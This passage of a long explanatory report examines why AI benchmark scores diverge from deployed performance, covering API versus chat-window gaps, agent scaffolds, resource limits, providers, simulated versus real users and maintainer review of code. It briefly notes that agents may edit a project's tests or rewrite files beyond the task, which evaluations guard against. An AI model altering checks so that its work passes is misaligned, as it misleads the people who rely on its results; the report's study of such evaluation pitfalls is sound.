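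Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chat window's behaviour through the API by adding hidden instructions that other people had published for five of the systems. This brought consistency close to the chat window's level but didn't close the accuracy gap. They put the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, at 6.5 points before and 6.4 after. Their results for each combination give smaller averages, 3.8 and 4.2, which support the same conclusion. When direction is included, the chat window's average shortfall shrinks from 3.4 points to about 0.5, but only because gaps in opposite directions now partly cancel. With the published instructions, GPT 5.3 Instant's API score on HellaSwag fell from 88.3% to 63.0%, although the chat window scored 91.3%. The published texts may be incomplete or out of date, so these results don't show that the real instructions have no effect.

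Settings didn't explain the gap either. Changing the temperature and a related sampling setting made no significant difference in any of eight comparisons, and changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in only one of eight. These trials covered just two benchmarks and four models.

The study's biggest weakness is that nobody outside the companies can verify that the API and the chat window used the same version of a model. For GPT 5.3, the researchers had to use an API name that ends in "latest", which doesn't identify a fixed version. Some of the gap may therefore come from a difference between models. The questions were also standard benchmark items, which people rarely type into a chat window. The main description of the procedure says that every question started a new chat, but an appendix describes BBQ questions that followed one another in a conversation. The researchers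 repeated BBQ with separate chats for two systems and got nearly the same scores, so the discrepancy probably matters little.

These results matter to anyone who chooses a chatbot subscription from published API scores. The shop is in a better position because its assistant, built on the API, isn't affected by ChatGPT's hidden instructions, and the shop can include its own instructions in the test. Subtracting 3.4 points from its lab score wouldn't reliably predict the assistant's performance, because the gap was different for every system and sometimes had the opposite sign.

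### How much the scaffold matters

The engineers need a scaffold to test an assistant that uses tools, and it may not be the one that customers get. Lu and colleagues ran their 94 company tasks on 14 combinations of six models and four commercial scaffolds. The highest score was 64.41 out of 100, by Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The same model scored 53.45 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

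With 94 tasks, the exact difference is uncertain, but others have found similar differences. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

A scaffold can have such a large effect because it determines which tools the model has, what information it receives after each step and when it must stop. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple one. After each action, the model receives the result and a reminder of how many tokens it has left. It can edit files with an Anthropic-style or OpenAI-style tool. The instructions say not to change the project's tests, because the benchmark uses its own tests to mark the fix. Without that instruction, a model could rename part of the program, update the tests to match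 and then fail even though its fix was good.

Companies also adjust their scaffolds to their own models. Anthropic began preparing Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before the model's release, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT-5.4 models did better in Codex than in a scaffold that offered only a command line. Such adjustments could be why Opus did worse in Codex, though Lu and colleagues' scores alone can't confirm it.

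A change of scaffold can also look like progress in AI. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, then retested the key models. The same models scored significantly higher. Epoch AI gives no figure for the rise, and because it made all three changes together, the effect of each is unknown. Its default graph now omits the older scores, which keeps readers from comparing them with the new ones.

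Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and a leading commercial one for finding the most a model can do. The shop has a different question, so it should use its own scaffold. If it is choosing between two models, it should also give each one instructions that suit it, so that the comparison is fair. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* lists each score with both the model and the agent used, and the shop could label its candidates the same way.

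### Code that was faster only on its own

An accurate test of one component can still be misleading about the whole product. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving the speed of GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one step of a model's computation on a graphics chip. Language models can now write new kernels, and testers usually time each one by itself.

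In the example, an agent rewrote one layer of an image-recognition model. The new layer was substantially faster when the researchers timed it alone on newly created random data, but the full model became slower when they put the layer into it.

The difference came from the chip's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. In the isolated test, the data was "cold", meaning the chip had to fetch it from slower memory, and the new code did well. In the full model, the previous layer had just produced the data, so much of it was still in the cache. The original code could use it quickly, so the new code lost its advantage.

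Zeng and colleagues describe two other ways an isolated test can mislead. A kernel may have a bug that makes it read past the end of its data. Tested alone, it often runs without error because the neighbouring memory happens to be readable, but in the full model the same bug can cause a crash. A kernel may also speed up the reading of a prompt without speeding up the writing of the reply.

Their solution is to use isolated tests to discard bad candidates quickly, and to accept a new kernel only if it makes the full model faster. This seems sensible for most software. They don't report how often a kernel that wins in isolation loses in the full model, so the example shows only that this can happen.

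The shop could have the same problem with its order database. A test database with a few hundred orders returns results instantly, so an assistant that makes six lookups per message seems fine. If the live database takes five seconds per lookup, the customer waits half a minute.

### Memory and time limits

When an agent runs programs, the computer's memory and processing power also affect the agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark specifies how much memory and processing power each task should have. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded those amounts, while the leaderboard's system allowed tasks to exceed them briefly.

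Anthropic ran the same model on the same tasks under six resource settings, ranging from the exact amount specified for each task to no limit. Under the strictest setting, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the resources cut this to 2.1%, but the model's score didn't change significantly, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Removing the limit altogether reduced infrastructure errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4. The agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory. The score was 6 points higher than under the strictest limit.

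A memory limit can favour one model over another. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of standard packages. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch. A buyer who saw only the scores might conclude that the second group was better at statistics.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic suggests treating leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points with scepticism unless the set-ups match. It has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the API is slower when busy, but hasn't measured this properly.

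Time limits cause a similar problem. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tested its tasks with plenty of spare resources and then gave each one an eight-hour limit, so the newest models now rarely run out of time. That suits a benchmark meant to measure ability, but it wouldn't suit the shop, whose customers won't wait eight hours. If the live assistant times out after 60 seconds, the test should also stop it after 60 seconds and count the case as a failure.

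Some test environments are broken. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including faulty instructions, faulty scoring programs and outside software that had changed since the release. Correcting them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents. The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old order and the new. The defects therefore made some agents' absolute scores much too low but mattered little for identifying the best one.

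### The same model from different providers

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so many companies sell access to the same one, but they don't all run it the same way. Some save memory by quantizing it, which means storing its numbers with less precision, and this can make the answers worse. *compar:IA* warns that some providers may do this without saying so.

*Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offer gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The best and worst differed by 4.8 points on a combined measure of quality and by 9.5 points on the 2025 AIME. Luck would account for some of the AIME gap, because the exam has only 30 questions and the gap is between the highest and lowest of 19 scores. The slowest replies also took up to 2.9 times as long on one service as on another, which could matter just as much to a customer.

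Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and found faults unrelated to the quality of the models. Some providers returned empty replies or cut replies off early. Others rejected requests because too many had arrived. One provider didn't receive the reasoning setting correctly from the service that forwarded Epoch AI's requests, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

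In this experiment, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. When it publishes scores for models, it normally makes sure that no such errors remain. Both choices are reasonable, because an overloaded provider doesn't make a model worse at science. The shop, though, should count an empty reply as a failure whatever caused it.

Epoch AI also found that providers were noticeably worse at running a newer model than an established one. This is a problem for evaluators, who want to test new models as soon as they come out. The choice of API format can also affect scores. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own format and the common one that OpenAI introduced.

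*DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts to five providers of Llama 3.1 8B and compared their output with that of a trusted copy of the model. Some providers matched the copy much more closely than others, but a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean worse output, and harmless differences in how providers format the input could explain part of the variation. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) concludes that a model's name isn't enough to identify what an application uses, because behaviour also depends on the provider and the time of the call. A shop that uses an open model should therefore run its test through the provider it plans to use, and repeat the test if it switches to a cheaper one.

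### When the product changes after the test

Even a perfect test describes the product as it was on the day. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product, none of which affected the API:

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | lower default reasoning effort, to shorten waits | users found the agent less intelligent |
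| March 26 | a fault in code meant to clear old reasoning once after an hour's idle time | the agent kept losing its earlier reasoning and repeated itself |
| April 16 | an instruction to keep replies short | coding quality fell |

Someone who tested the models only through the API would have seen no change. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first either. The company had tested the April instruction for several weeks and found no decline. It found a 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of tests during the investigation.

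The March 26 fault shows what automated tests can miss. It appeared only after a user had left a session idle for more than an hour. The shop's simulated customers reply immediately, so none of the 12,000 test conversations would have triggered it. Real customers often leave to look for a receipt and come back much later.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's hidden instructions, to introduce risky changes gradually, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. The last of these is probably the easiest for a small company to copy.

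A model can also change without any action by the shop, because some API names refer to whatever version is newest. Others refer to a dated version. The shop should use a dated name where the provider offers one, and test again before moving to the next version. Many companies aren't ready for this. In a survey of 27 AI product companies by Lu and colleagues, 63% had low confidence in whether model updates improved their products, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task.

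### What to record, and a cheap check

The shop can't explain a change in its score unless it knows what else changed. For every run, its engineers should keep a record like this:

| Part | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model | exact version, provider, API format, date and time |
| Settings | reasoning effort, temperature, token limits |
| Instructions | the full hidden text |
| Scaffold | software version, available tools, memory and retrieval settings |
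| Data | date of the order database and the policy documents |
| Computer | guaranteed memory, the level at which a task stops, time limit |
| Errors | empty replies, time-outs and retries, and how they counted |
| Test | version of the cases and of the scorer, and any excluded cases |

Excluded cases are easy to forget. Epoch AI, for example, leaves out 16 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its machines. It also keeps a dated log of its changes and notes whether it expects each to affect scores.

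Terminal-Bench uses a three-part version number for a similar purpose. A change in the first part means that testers must run the agents again, for example because a task has more memory. A change in the second part means they only need to mark the old results again, and a change in the third leaves the old results valid. With this system, the shop would know to run new conversations if it replaced the order database, but only to mark the old ones again if it made the judge stricter.

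The record describes the test set-up but doesn't show whether it behaves like the product. To find out, the engineers can pick 100 of the 600 cases at random and run each one once in the test set-up and once through the finished assistant. They would need test customer accounts so that nobody gets a real refund by mistake. They should run the two versions close together in time, as Wang and colleagues did. At about $0.25 each, the 200 conversations would cost roughly $50.

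Suppose 12 cases pass only in the test set-up and 4 pass only in the product. The test set-up then scores 8 points higher. Using the same formula as for two models, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √((0.16 − 0.08²)/100) = 7.7 points,

so the gap is just large enough to be convincing. The engineers shouldn't worry about the 16 disagreements as such. With the run-to-run variance of 0.04 assumed earlier, about 8 cases in 100 would come out differently even if they ran the same set-up twice. What matters is that most of the disagreements go in one direction.

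A check of this size can reveal a missing tool or outdated instructions, but probably not a gap of 3.4 points. Establishing a gap that small would take about 530 cases at the same rate of disagreement. Running all 600 cases through the product costs only about $150, so the shop might as well do that before a major release.

If the check shows a gap, the engineers should first read the 12 conversations that failed only in the product. They can then make the test set-up more like the product one layer at a time, starting with the live instructions, and rerun those cases after each change. The check can show only differences caused by the running environment, because in both runs the engineers wrote the cases and a language model plays the customer.

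## Replacing the user: simulated people and real ones

The shop's engineers can't test a whole conversation with a fixed script, because each customer message depends on the assistant's last reply. If the assistant asks for a postcode and the script supplies an order number, the rest of the conversation makes no sense. In most automated tests, another language model therefore plays the customer. *T1-Bench* (June 2026), a benchmark of service agents, still uses a simulated customer and needs no people during a test.

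Testers could do without a user by letting the agent do everything itself, but that makes the job easier. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave agents faulty phone services to repair. The agents succeeded around 20% less often when they had to guide a customer through the steps than when they controlled the phone themselves.

### How a simulated customer works

τ-bench, a widely used test of this kind, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent gets the company's rules and a set of tools for reading and changing its database. The simulated user gets separate instructions, which the agent never sees. One retail task includes these:

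| Part | Instructions to the simulated user |
|---|---|
| Goal | exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home |
| Facts | name, postcode, order number |
| Fallback | if no keyboard fits, exchange only the thermostat |
| Persona | detail-oriented, wants everything settled in one go |

The conversation ends when the simulated user signals that it has finished, or after a set number of turns. Software then compares the final database with the one correct result and checks that the agent's replies contained any information the customer needed. This scoring may differ from customers' own judgments of success.

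The simulated user can also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 40% for τ-bench's simulated retail customers, including 12% critical errors. In their own telecom tasks, they gave the simulated user a mock phone with functions such as toggling airplane mode, so it could check the phone's state instead of inventing it. The error rate fell to 16%, with 6% critical.

Some of these mistakes raise the agent's score and others lower it. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, labels each critical error by the simulated user as having helped or hindered the agent. For example, it checks whether the simulated user supplies a postcode or product size that is missing from its instructions.

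A simulated user that follows its instructions perfectly can still behave unlike a real customer, because the instructions contain every necessary fact and a real customer may not know which facts matter.

### The Oxford trial

A medical trial shows how much can go wrong when people use a capable model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a good answer might name.

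Most participants played the patient in two scenarios. For each, they chose a level of care and named the conditions they thought relevant. One group could ask GPT-4o, another Llama 3 and a third Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

When the models were given the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, and people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

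The first losses occurred because people often gave the models incomplete information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

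The models therefore had less information, and they mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Small differences in what users wrote could also change the models' advice. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

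People then failed to use many of the correct suggestions. A relevant condition came up in about two thirds of conversations, but at most about half of those conversations led to a correct answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people chose barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

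Some of the drop from 94.9% may be due to the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so longer answers were more likely to count, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average. The participants were also healthy people acting as patients. But neither point explains why people with a chatbot did worse than people without one.

The usual tests would not have predicted this result. The researchers gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did using the models. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

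Simulated patients were little better at predicting how real users would do. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations and was told to use everyday language and short messages. It named a relevant condition in 60.7% of them and chose the right level of care in 57.3%. The simulated patients were also far too consistent, choosing the right level of care either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

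The simulated results also did little to predict which scenarios people would find hard. For the level of care, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two sets of scores. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they give no reason to trust the simulation.

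Bean, Payne and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. A model that asked the right questions could recover much of the information people leave out. The researchers expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether people using them would do better. Finding out would require repeating the trial with current models and real people.

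### What people do differently

The shop's case is closer to τ-bench. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people for each task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. They found four kinds of difference in behaviour:

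| Behaviour | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 29.0% of messages had three words or fewer, 15.3% were polite | GPT-4o: 1.0% and 49.0% |
| Information | 2.6 details such as order numbers per message | UserLM-8B: 4.8 |
| Uncertainty | in 7.3% of messages | GPT-4o: 14.6%, UserLM-8B: 3.0% |
| Reaction to trouble | a change of plan in 8.4% of messages, some angry remarks | GPT-4o: 19.1%, fewer angry remarks |

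In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the real person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person in eight. In another task, the agent brought up the wrong flight reservation. The person repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to one of the reservations anyway.

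Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into an index from 0 to 100, which averages six scores: one for each of the four behaviours, one for how closely the agent's success rates with simulated users match those with people, and one for how closely the simulated users' ratings of the agent match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The three groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

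A more capable model doesn't necessarily simulate customers better. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 on the index, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1. This may be because companies train their models to be helpful and clear, while real customers are often unhelpful and unclear.

The index is a rough measure because it relies largely on lists of words. It can count "instead" as a reaction to an error when the agent has made none. The researchers also used a language model to screen out participants who played their parts carelessly. This may have removed some of the awkwardness that real customers would show, in which case the true gap is larger.

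Telling a simulated user to act more like a person didn't work well in one test. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after mistakes. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. However, expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% among people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was only one prompt, and a better one may exist.

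### Which people a simulated user resembles

Most of Zhou and colleagues' participants spoke English as their first language, and all lived in one country. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person did four of 18 τ-bench retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

The researchers first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the average success rate with simulated users was 50%. The rate was 45.2% when people in the United States played the customer.

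The overall difference was modest, but the differences were larger for some groups of tasks. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The simulation therefore underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on some easier ones.

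Part of this pattern probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. Five runs is a small sample, and a task that simulated customers would complete 20% of the time in the long run has about a one in three chance of failing all five. Some of the "0%" tasks would therefore have done better in another five runs with the same simulated customers, and some of the "100%" tasks would have done worse. The errors at the two extremes are probably smaller than they look.

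The differences between groups don't depend on the sorting in this way, because everyone faced the same tasks. Among the Americans, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average from simulated customers was therefore almost exactly right for the first group but nearly 11 points too high for the second. Among people over 55, the two groups' success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people.

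Seshadri and colleagues also measured the average error across difficulty levels, ignoring its direction. It was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 both for Indians and for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent's success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

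Adding a name and a city to the simulated user's instructions reduced the average error by 7.9 points for India, increased it by 8.6 for Kenya and made almost no difference for Nigeria. A shop with customers in several countries therefore can't fix its simulation by giving the simulated users local names and cities.

### Whether the simulated score is too high

Both τ-bench studies found simulated users too polite, and both found that they usually make the agent look better on average than it is with people. Zhou and colleagues put the agent's success rate at 63.6% with people and as high as 77.8% with simulated customers. They call this an "easy mode". The Oxford trial points the same way:

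| Comparison | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford trial, naming a relevant condition | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Oxford trial, level of care | 57.3% | under 44.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues, all tasks | up to 77.8% | 63.6% |
| Seshadri and colleagues, United States, all tasks | 50.0% | 45.2% |
| Seshadri and colleagues, United States, hardest tasks | 0% | 30.8% |

The disagreement is mainly about hard tasks. If simulated users were an "easy mode", they should make every task easier, but Seshadri and colleagues found that they made the hardest ones harder, even if their method exaggerates the effect. Both findings can be true, because Zhou and colleagues stress an average over 165 tasks, which could hide some on which people did better. The studies also used different agents, and GPT-5.2 may do better than GPT-4o with whatever caused the failures on hard tasks.

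The choice of simulator can also determine whether a test overestimates or underestimates success with real people. Four models that developers had trained specially to imitate people all gave lower success rates than real people did. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites such training as making simulation more realistic and exposing weaknesses that cooperative simulated users hide. But Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates from their four models to poor performance at following complicated instructions. One model sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A lower success rate is therefore not evidence that a test is more realistic.

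Even among ordinary models, the choice of which one plays the customer affects the score. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, the same agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The shop can expect its lab score to be too high, but it can't tell from these studies by how much.

### What simulated users are good for

Simulated users are still the only practical way to run thousands of conversations. Seshadri and colleagues' participants needed about nine minutes per task. At that speed, the shop's 12,000 conversations would take people 1,800 hours and cost $36,000 at $20 an hour, compared with about $820 for simulated customers. The engineers can also run the same simulated customers against a new version of the assistant the next day, whereas a person who has already done a case knows what the assistant will ask.

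Simulated customers can also be designed to be difficult. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes ones that write incomplete or poorly expressed messages but eventually provide everything the agent needs. If the agent fails, engineers know that the task was still possible. They learn what kind of behaviour causes trouble, but not how often real customers behave that way.

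Zhou and colleagues recommend simulation for broad comparisons between agents, followed by a smaller test with people. This works if the simulation error is about the same for every agent. Their study can't show that it is, because they tested only one agent with people, as did Seshadri and colleagues.

Evidence from training suggests that improvement with a simulated user may not carry over to real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a language model playing a user had improved with that simulated user, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred a copy trained with a simulator fitted to real users' messages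 58% of the time.

The shop could run into the same problem without training anything. If its engineers keep adjusting the assistant's instructions to raise its score with simulated customers, part of the gain will come from fitting the instructions to those particular simulations. Suh and colleagues found that the assistant trained on a role-playing model also did much worse with a different type of simulator. The engineers can therefore test each improvement on a second type of simulated customer that they never use for adjustments. If the improvement disappears, it probably won't help real customers either.

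### Checking a simulator against a small group of people

The shop first has to decide what its simulated customers should reproduce. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) distinguish between sounding like real users and producing the same successes and failures as real users do. They compared several ways of simulating users, using sessions from Zhou and colleagues' study, and the methods ranked differently on the two standards. Producing the same successes and failures matters more for a test of the assistant.

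The engineers can then choose 100 of the 600 cases, covering all three types of request and both easy and hard ones. If they want to compare results by difficulty, they should measure difficulty in separate runs, to avoid the sorting problem described above. They recruit people who resemble the shop's customers in age and dialect, give each one a goal and the necessary facts, and let them write as they like. Each case runs once with a person and once with a simulated customer, using the same version of the assistant and the same scorer. At nine minutes each, the human conversations take 15 hours and cost $300.

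Suppose the assistant passes 82 cases with simulated customers and 70 with people. Twenty cases pass only with simulated customers and eight only with people. The gap is 12 points, and by the same formula as for two models, its 95% margin is

1.96 × √((0.28 − 0.12²)/100) = 10.1 points.

The simulation is clearly too easy, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 22 points.

In this example, the simulated conversations are nearly useless for estimating the pass rate. The 70% from people alone has a margin of ±9.0 points. If the engineers instead took the simulated score from all 600 cases and subtracted the gap, the margin would be about ±10 points, because the gap is so uncertain. Simulated customers got the same result as people on 72% of cases, and they would have to do so on roughly 80% or more to make the estimate more precise.

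The engineers should also read the 28 conversations that came out differently, because even when pass rates are equal, the failures can have different causes. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations but only 24.5% of the human ones. The customer alone was at fault in 62.2% of the human conversations, for example because they misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. A shop that looked only at simulated failures would focus on fixing the agent's mistakes, when making the agent's questions clearer might help more.

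An LLM judge is a poor way to decide whether a simulated customer is realistic. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (Veyret, Brabant and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini judged technical support conversations and rated the customers it had played as more coherent than real ones, 4.98 against 4.52. Sixteen volunteers, who didn't know which conversations were real, found GPT-4o-mini's conversations the least realistic of all.

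The volunteers could barely distinguish real conversations from those of a small model that the researchers had trained on about 88,000 real support chats. A program trained to tell them apart was right 97.7% of the time, so simulated customers can differ from real ones in ways people don't notice. Veyret and colleagues didn't test whether an assistant succeeds as often with their simulated customers as with real ones. Still, if the shop has enough old chats with human staff, training a small model on them looks more promising than writing longer instructions for a large one.

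If the engineers improve the simulator after the first comparison, they need new human conversations to check it, because the changes may only have fitted it to those 100 people. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping one set of conversations for improving the simulator and another for checking it. The engineers should also record which model plays the customer in each run, and keep that model fixed across runs.

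Before relying on simulated customers to choose between two versions of the assistant, the shop should have people try both versions on the same cases. This takes another 100 conversations and $300. If people and simulated customers favour the same version, the engineers can use simulation more confidently for similar choices. A test this small can't confirm a lead of two or three points, though, and a paid tester pretending to return a kettle has less reason to argue, or to give up, than a customer who wants a refund. The engineers should repeat the test after any major change to how the assistant talks to customers.

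## Scoring: passing the automatic check and being accepted in use

When a test conversation ends, software determines whether the assistant passed. It can compare the answer, or the final contents of a database, with a stored correct version, run tests on any program the assistant wrote, or have an LLM judge the result. All three methods replace a person who would accept or reject the work in practice, such as a customer or a programmer.

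| Scorer | What it checks | Faults it can miss | Good work it can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match or final state | whether the answer or database matches the stored one | a wrong delivery date the assistant gave along the way | a different solution that the customer preferred |
| Program tests | whether the code gives the expected results | code that is hard to read or breaks something no test covers | correct code that uses a different function name |
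| LLM judge | whether the reply seems to meet written criteria | a mistake in a fluent, plausible reply | a correct reply that leaves out a minor detail |

A false pass is work that the scorer accepts but the people concerned would reject, and a false fail is work that the scorer rejects but they would accept. The most practical way to measure them is to find the share of the scorer's passes that people would reject and the share of its failures that people would accept. Some researchers divide by other totals, so published rates aren't always comparable.

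### Code that passed its tests but not its review

SWE-bench Verified scores a bug fix by running two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and the other checks that the rest of the program still works. In March 2026, METR published a study of whether maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into a project, would accept fixes that pass both sets.

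Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 code changes that AI agents had written for 95 tasks. The agents ran on five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change. Nearly all the AI changes they saw had passed the tests, because METR counted changes that failed as rejected and showed the maintainers only 31 of those.

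The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged (added to their code), and accepted only 68% of them. Some of the rejections were a matter of taste, and the maintainers were also looking at old problems without the automatic checks they normally rely on. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest acceptance rate that good changes could be expected to reach, and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its normalised rate would be 34% / 68% = 50%.

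After this adjustment, the models' test scores averaged 24 points higher than their acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The 68% baseline is the least certain number in the calculation. It is based on 47 changes, which gives it a 95% margin of about ±13 points, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The two gaps together imply that maintainers accepted about 23% of the models' attempts before normalisation. If the true acceptance rate for human changes were 55%, the normalised gap would be about 16 points, and if it were 81%, the gap would be about 30. The gap is large in either case, but the 24-point figure is a rough estimate.

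The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Some changes were poor code, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program. Some didn't fix the bug properly, which means the tests had missed what they were supposed to check.

The reasons differed between models. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, and most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. A buyer comparing the models only by test scores would have missed both differences.

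METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of passing review. Each agent got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. METR also thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the quality problems. But the review was lenient in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

Acceptance may also have improved more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence is weak. The standard error was 5.5 points, the difference shrank to 4.1 points when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, and in one of the three projects acceptance improved faster than test scores.

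### Benchmarks that ask whether maintainers would merge the code

The models in METR's study are now more than a year old, and newer benchmarks are designed to score quality directly. The best known is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and their marking criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task.

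Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. The criteria use several kinds of check:

- Hidden tests check that the new code works, and a language model first adapts some of them so that they don't reject correct code for using different names.
- The agent's own tests have to fail on the original code, because a test that passes on broken code is useless.
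- Limits on the files and lines changed catch agents that rewrite things nobody asked them to touch.
- An LLM judge reviews style and design.

One task asks for a new function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning, but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if a programmer later changed where the function sends warnings, the remaining lines would still go to the error output, a flaw the maintainer had made a reason to reject the code.

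In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Scores have risen quickly since then. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in late October, introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. It also penalises changes that fix a bug in one place but leave the same bug in another.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
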